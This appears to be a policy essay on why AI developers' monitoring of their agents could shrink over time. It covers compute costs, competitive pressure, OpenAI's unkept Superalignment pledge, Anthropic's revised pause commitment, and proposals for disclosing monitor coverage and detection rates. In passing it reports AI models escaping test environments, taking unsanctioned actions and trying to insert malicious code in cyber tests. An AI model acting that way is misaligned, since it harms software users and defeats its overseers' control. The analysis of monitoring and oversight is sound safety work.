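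Investors and journalists also compare AI companies by their compute margins, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing used to serve customers. Bergen (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had better margins than Anthropic on paid accounts, while Anthropic spent more efficiently on servers overall. Monitoring customers' agents lowers this margin. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent $4 billion on inference, a margin of 33%. Monitoring half of that inference at a 20% overhead would have cost $400 million and cut the margin to 27%.

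The Next Web points out that OpenAI is adding to its costs by paying for its internal monitoring itself, though it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public. PitchBook (2026) reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic had filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June and was projecting its first profitable quarter, and that OpenAI planned to list in the last quarter of 2026 at a valuation near $1 trillion.

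Listing on a stock exchange could either protect a developer's monitoring or weaken it. Public companies have to disclose important risks, and shareholders can sue if a company hides them. But investors see compute costs every quarter, and no developer tells them its monitoring's detection rate. A company that lets its monitoring weaken can report a better margin immediately, while the added risk may not show for years.

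Competition can push a developer to drop monitoring even when monitoring saves it money. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million a year on monitoring, and each avoids $120 million of its own losses as a result. Either would monitor if it had no competitor. But if one drops monitoring and uses the freed chips to win customers, taking $50 million of profit from the other, it saves $100 million, gains $50 million and suffers $120 million in extra losses, so it comes out $30 million ahead. The developer that still monitors loses $50 million. If it drops monitoring too, it wins its customers back and reduces its loss to $20 million. Both therefore stop, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had kept monitoring. Outsiders also suffer harm that neither developer counted.

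The example assumes that customers don't care about monitoring and that neither developer can hold the other to an agreement. The real market has some of this structure. Days before OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted and how robust it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

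### A pledge that OpenAI did not keep

Freedman's doubt has a precedent. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. This 20% is unrelated to the later monitoring overhead.

Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Researchers could apply for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its compute budget, but the leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who co-led the team,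 said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Sam Altman and lost the fight that followed. Another said the trouble had been there from the beginning. Sources also said once Sutskever stopped taking part, nobody on the team had enough standing in the company to argue for its share.

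The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The announcement didn't make clear who would get the compute. OpenAI called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the pledge too.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the pledged compute would soon have been a small share of its total. If the compute it had secured by July 2023 was the 0.2 gigawatts Friar gives for that year, a fifth of it was 0.04 gigawatts. Used continuously, that would have been 7% of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 2% in 2025. If OpenAI had instead used 5% of the secured compute each year, the shares would have been 1.7% and 0.5%. (The pledge may have included chips ordered but not yet received, which would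 raise all these figures.) daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives the team's actual share as 1 to 2%.

Monitoring is in a stronger position than Superalignment was. OpenAI's rules require monitoring for certain models and tools, so the monitors' compute grows with the work they cover, without anyone having to argue for it each quarter. Superalignment had to compete for chips with teams whose results brought in money. But OpenAI has not promised to keep its monitoring overhead at any particular level. If the overhead fell from 20% to 5% next year, the company would have broken no commitment, and outsiders might not find out.

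### A commitment that Anthropic changed in public

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company says its models need. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

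Anthropic made this change openly, which is better than depriving a team of chips, but the reason for it still matters for monitoring. If a review found that Anthropic's monitors missed too much, the strongest remedy would be to stop until they improved. Under the company's policy, whether it would stop now depends on how close its rivals are. When several companies release comparable models within weeks of one another, none of them has a significant lead.

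Anthropic may still stop despite the change, as it did when it paused riskier training over the summer. But that pause was voluntary, and Anthropic could choose differently when pausing would cost more.

### Why monitoring grew in 2026

Since July 2026, most of the evidence has pointed the other way. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta also reported similar escapes in their own testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

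OpenAI widened its monitoring in August and again by the end of October, and Anthropic extended its own, so coverage rose in the first months after Freedman voiced his doubt. This is only weak evidence against him, because one would expect companies to be most careful in the months after a public failure. It would be stronger evidence if coverage held up after a long quiet period, when the monitors had mostly produced false alarms and a rival had just cut its prices.

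Even then, self-interest could help protect monitoring. thezvi quotes Joshua Saxe, who described OpenAI's pause as what a rational company would do, because nobody wants to train models that break out of their test environments and create security and legal risks. On this view, companies already have a commercial reason to monitor, since failing to contain their agents may lead to lawsuits, lost contracts and ruined training runs.

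thezvi's reply is that OpenAI had for a long time been less careful than even its own interests required. The argument from self-interest works only if companies estimate their own losses reasonably well, and before July OpenAI evidently did not. It left the evaluations in question without misalignment monitors, and then lost weeks of work to pauses. A company that has made such a mistake will probably correct it. Whether it remembers the lesson after its managers and safety staff have changed is less clear, and The Next Web mentions a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams.

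Customers are another possible source of support for monitoring. A business that lets an agent edit its files or spend its money has good reason to want a monitor on it, and OpenAI now monitors Astra when customers use it with tools. But customers notice delays and false alarms every week, and they rarely learn of the accidents a monitor prevents. Without a published detection rate, they can't easily tell a good monitor from a cheap one. They also have little reason to care how OpenAI monitors its research agents, whose mistakes they may never hear about.

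### If only a small team cares

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks scenarios by the political will to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, and so by how much time and compute safety work would get.

| Plan | Who supports safety work | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years and extensive investment |
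| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Limited compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates that nobody can check against a track record. The ranking of the plans is useful even without the figures, because a developer whose monitoring budget shrinks through small changes is moving from Plan C towards Plan D. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

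In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI at Redwood Research, describes a version of Plan D in which ten employees worry about misalignment and the rest of the company mostly doesn't. The ten can do what they like as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Shlegeris imagines them with about 3% of the company's compute. In the comments, Greenblatt explains that ten people at a company with 1,000 researchers would get about 1% based on headcount alone, but could get more for work with an obvious use, such as monitoring internal deployments. Another commenter thinks 0.3% is more realistic, because the company would value the team's work less than other research.

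The formula from the first section shows how much monitoring these budgets would cover. The next table compares OpenAI's 20% overhead with the 1.2% overhead of the hypothetical staged system, assuming that inference is half of the company's compute and that the team uses its whole budget for monitoring.

| Team's share of company compute | Inference monitored at 20% overhead | Inference monitored at 1.2% overhead |
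|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | All of it |
| 1% | 10% | All of it |
| 0.3% | 3% | Half |

Staged monitoring would therefore survive a severe loss of support, though the hypothetical system caught only 73% of harmful sessions. It mostly needs engineering that a company can do in advance, while it still has the money and the will, so even a company that can currently afford expensive monitors has a practical reason to develop cheap ones.

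Compute may not be the tightest limit on such a team. Shlegeris expects the company to roll back any measure that makes other people's work harder. That rules out most blocking monitoring, since agents would have to wait for it. A commenter who doubts that any useful measure is free of friction still thinks asynchronous monitoring of internal deployments is feasible, especially if it also produces analyses that the rest of the company wants. Those could be analyses of ordinary mistakes, since most of what Google DeepMind's prototype flagged came from agents that had misread an instruction or gone too far. People outside the safety team would have reason to support a monitor that finds such mistakes. The team's ten members would still need someone with authority to act on the alerts.

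### Rules a company can set for itself

With little effort, a developer can make it harder for monitoring to shrink unnoticed. For example, it can configure its computing cluster to block any job that should have a monitor but doesn't. Skipping the monitor then requires a deliberate exemption, which leaves a record.

The difficulty comes when the monitoring system breaks down. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, asks whether people would accept monitoring that stops all work whenever it fails. Suppose the system is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. With 30,000 agents running, as on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, stopping them all during outages would lose about 260,000 hours of agents' work a year, while letting them continue would leave that work unmonitored. A developer could stop only the agents with dangerous access and let the others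 continue.

Exemptions also need an end date. If a company grants ten a month and never withdraws any, it has 120 after a year. If each lapses after three months unless someone renews it, the company has about 30 at a time, plus any it has renewed. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name someone who can allow temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no one who can withdraw that permission or who is responsible for updating the policies behind access controls and sandboxes. Companies may well have such people without mentioning them, but where no one has these responsibilities, exemptions will tend to accumulate.

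OpenAI goes further for models with Astra's capabilities. It says its safeguards must be able to detect and contain seriously harmful actions quickly, both during internal development and after release. If the company sticks to this, managers who want the next model have a reason to want good monitoring, because they can't proceed without it. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition, and it will do so when the pressure to release is greatest.

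### What outsiders could ask for

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers publish the fraction of their models' output that monitors cover in each type of deployment, and how long it takes to detect an attack. Developers would also write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that resemble the actions of a misaligned model, and report how many reach a human reviewer and how many of those the reviewer escalates.

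Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. Suppose a company's monitors flag 90 of 100 synthetic attacks, filters discard 30 of those, and reviewers escalate 48 of the remaining 60. If the monitors cover 80% of the company's real activity, the company would escalate about 38 of 100 similar real attacks, yet it could truthfully publish the 90% figure. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

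These figures don't include compute, but they would reveal most reductions in monitoring better than a compute budget would. Narrower coverage and sparser sampling would lower the reported fraction of output that is monitored, and a weaker monitor would miss more synthetic attacks. Trimming a rule would affect the results only if the tests still included the kind of attack the rule was meant to catch. GovAI says the synthetic attacks must resemble real ones for the results to be meaningful, and a company under pressure could make its tests easier without disclosing it.

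Carlucci and colleagues suggest other measures that would show drift, such as the number and age of exceptions, and the volume of agents' code compared with reviewers' capacity to read it. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so they propose publishing only aggregates and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. An auditor would need the same figures at regular intervals, because a single inspection can't show whether they are rising or falling.

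The law requires much less. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. They must also assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and submit quarterly summaries, according to Help Net Security. Covering internal use is valuable for monitoring research agents, which a law limited to released products would miss. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. But Carlucci and colleagues find that current rules don't generally require figures on how well controls work in daily operation. A developer could describe its monitoring accurately in a framework and then let coverage fall for a year. A framework that stated a coverage figure would give better protection, because the company would have to lower the figure publicly if it reduced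 coverage.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers more but is legally weaker, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). All three could help protect a monitoring budget, especially a board committee that saw detection rates alongside costs.

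Outside evaluators who work inside a company can examine what a framework leaves out. The Apollo Research staff who are to spend four months at OpenAI should be able to learn far more about its monitors than any reader of its posts. Four months is long enough to find gaps but probably too short to see gradual drift, unless they or someone else repeats the same tests later. OpenAI may also ask them to leave confidential information out of their reports, which could include the coverage and cost figures that outsiders lack.

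None of these laws, agreements or proposals is known to set a minimum for monitoring, whether as a share of compute, a level of coverage or a detection rate. A minimum would need careful wording, because a company could meet a required overhead of 20% by monitoring a few projects intensively and exempting the rest, or meet a coverage requirement of 100% with a probe that caught very little. A rule that combined coverage with a detection rate in independent tests would be harder to satisfy without effective monitoring, though someone would have to keep the tests realistic as models changed.

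Developers themselves might benefit from such a rule. In the example of the two developers, each stopped monitoring only because the other could take its customers. If both had to monitor, neither could take the other's customers by stopping, and each would be $20 million better off than if both had stopped. When OpenAI announced its 20% overhead, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI in business, called for common policies and standards across AI companies.
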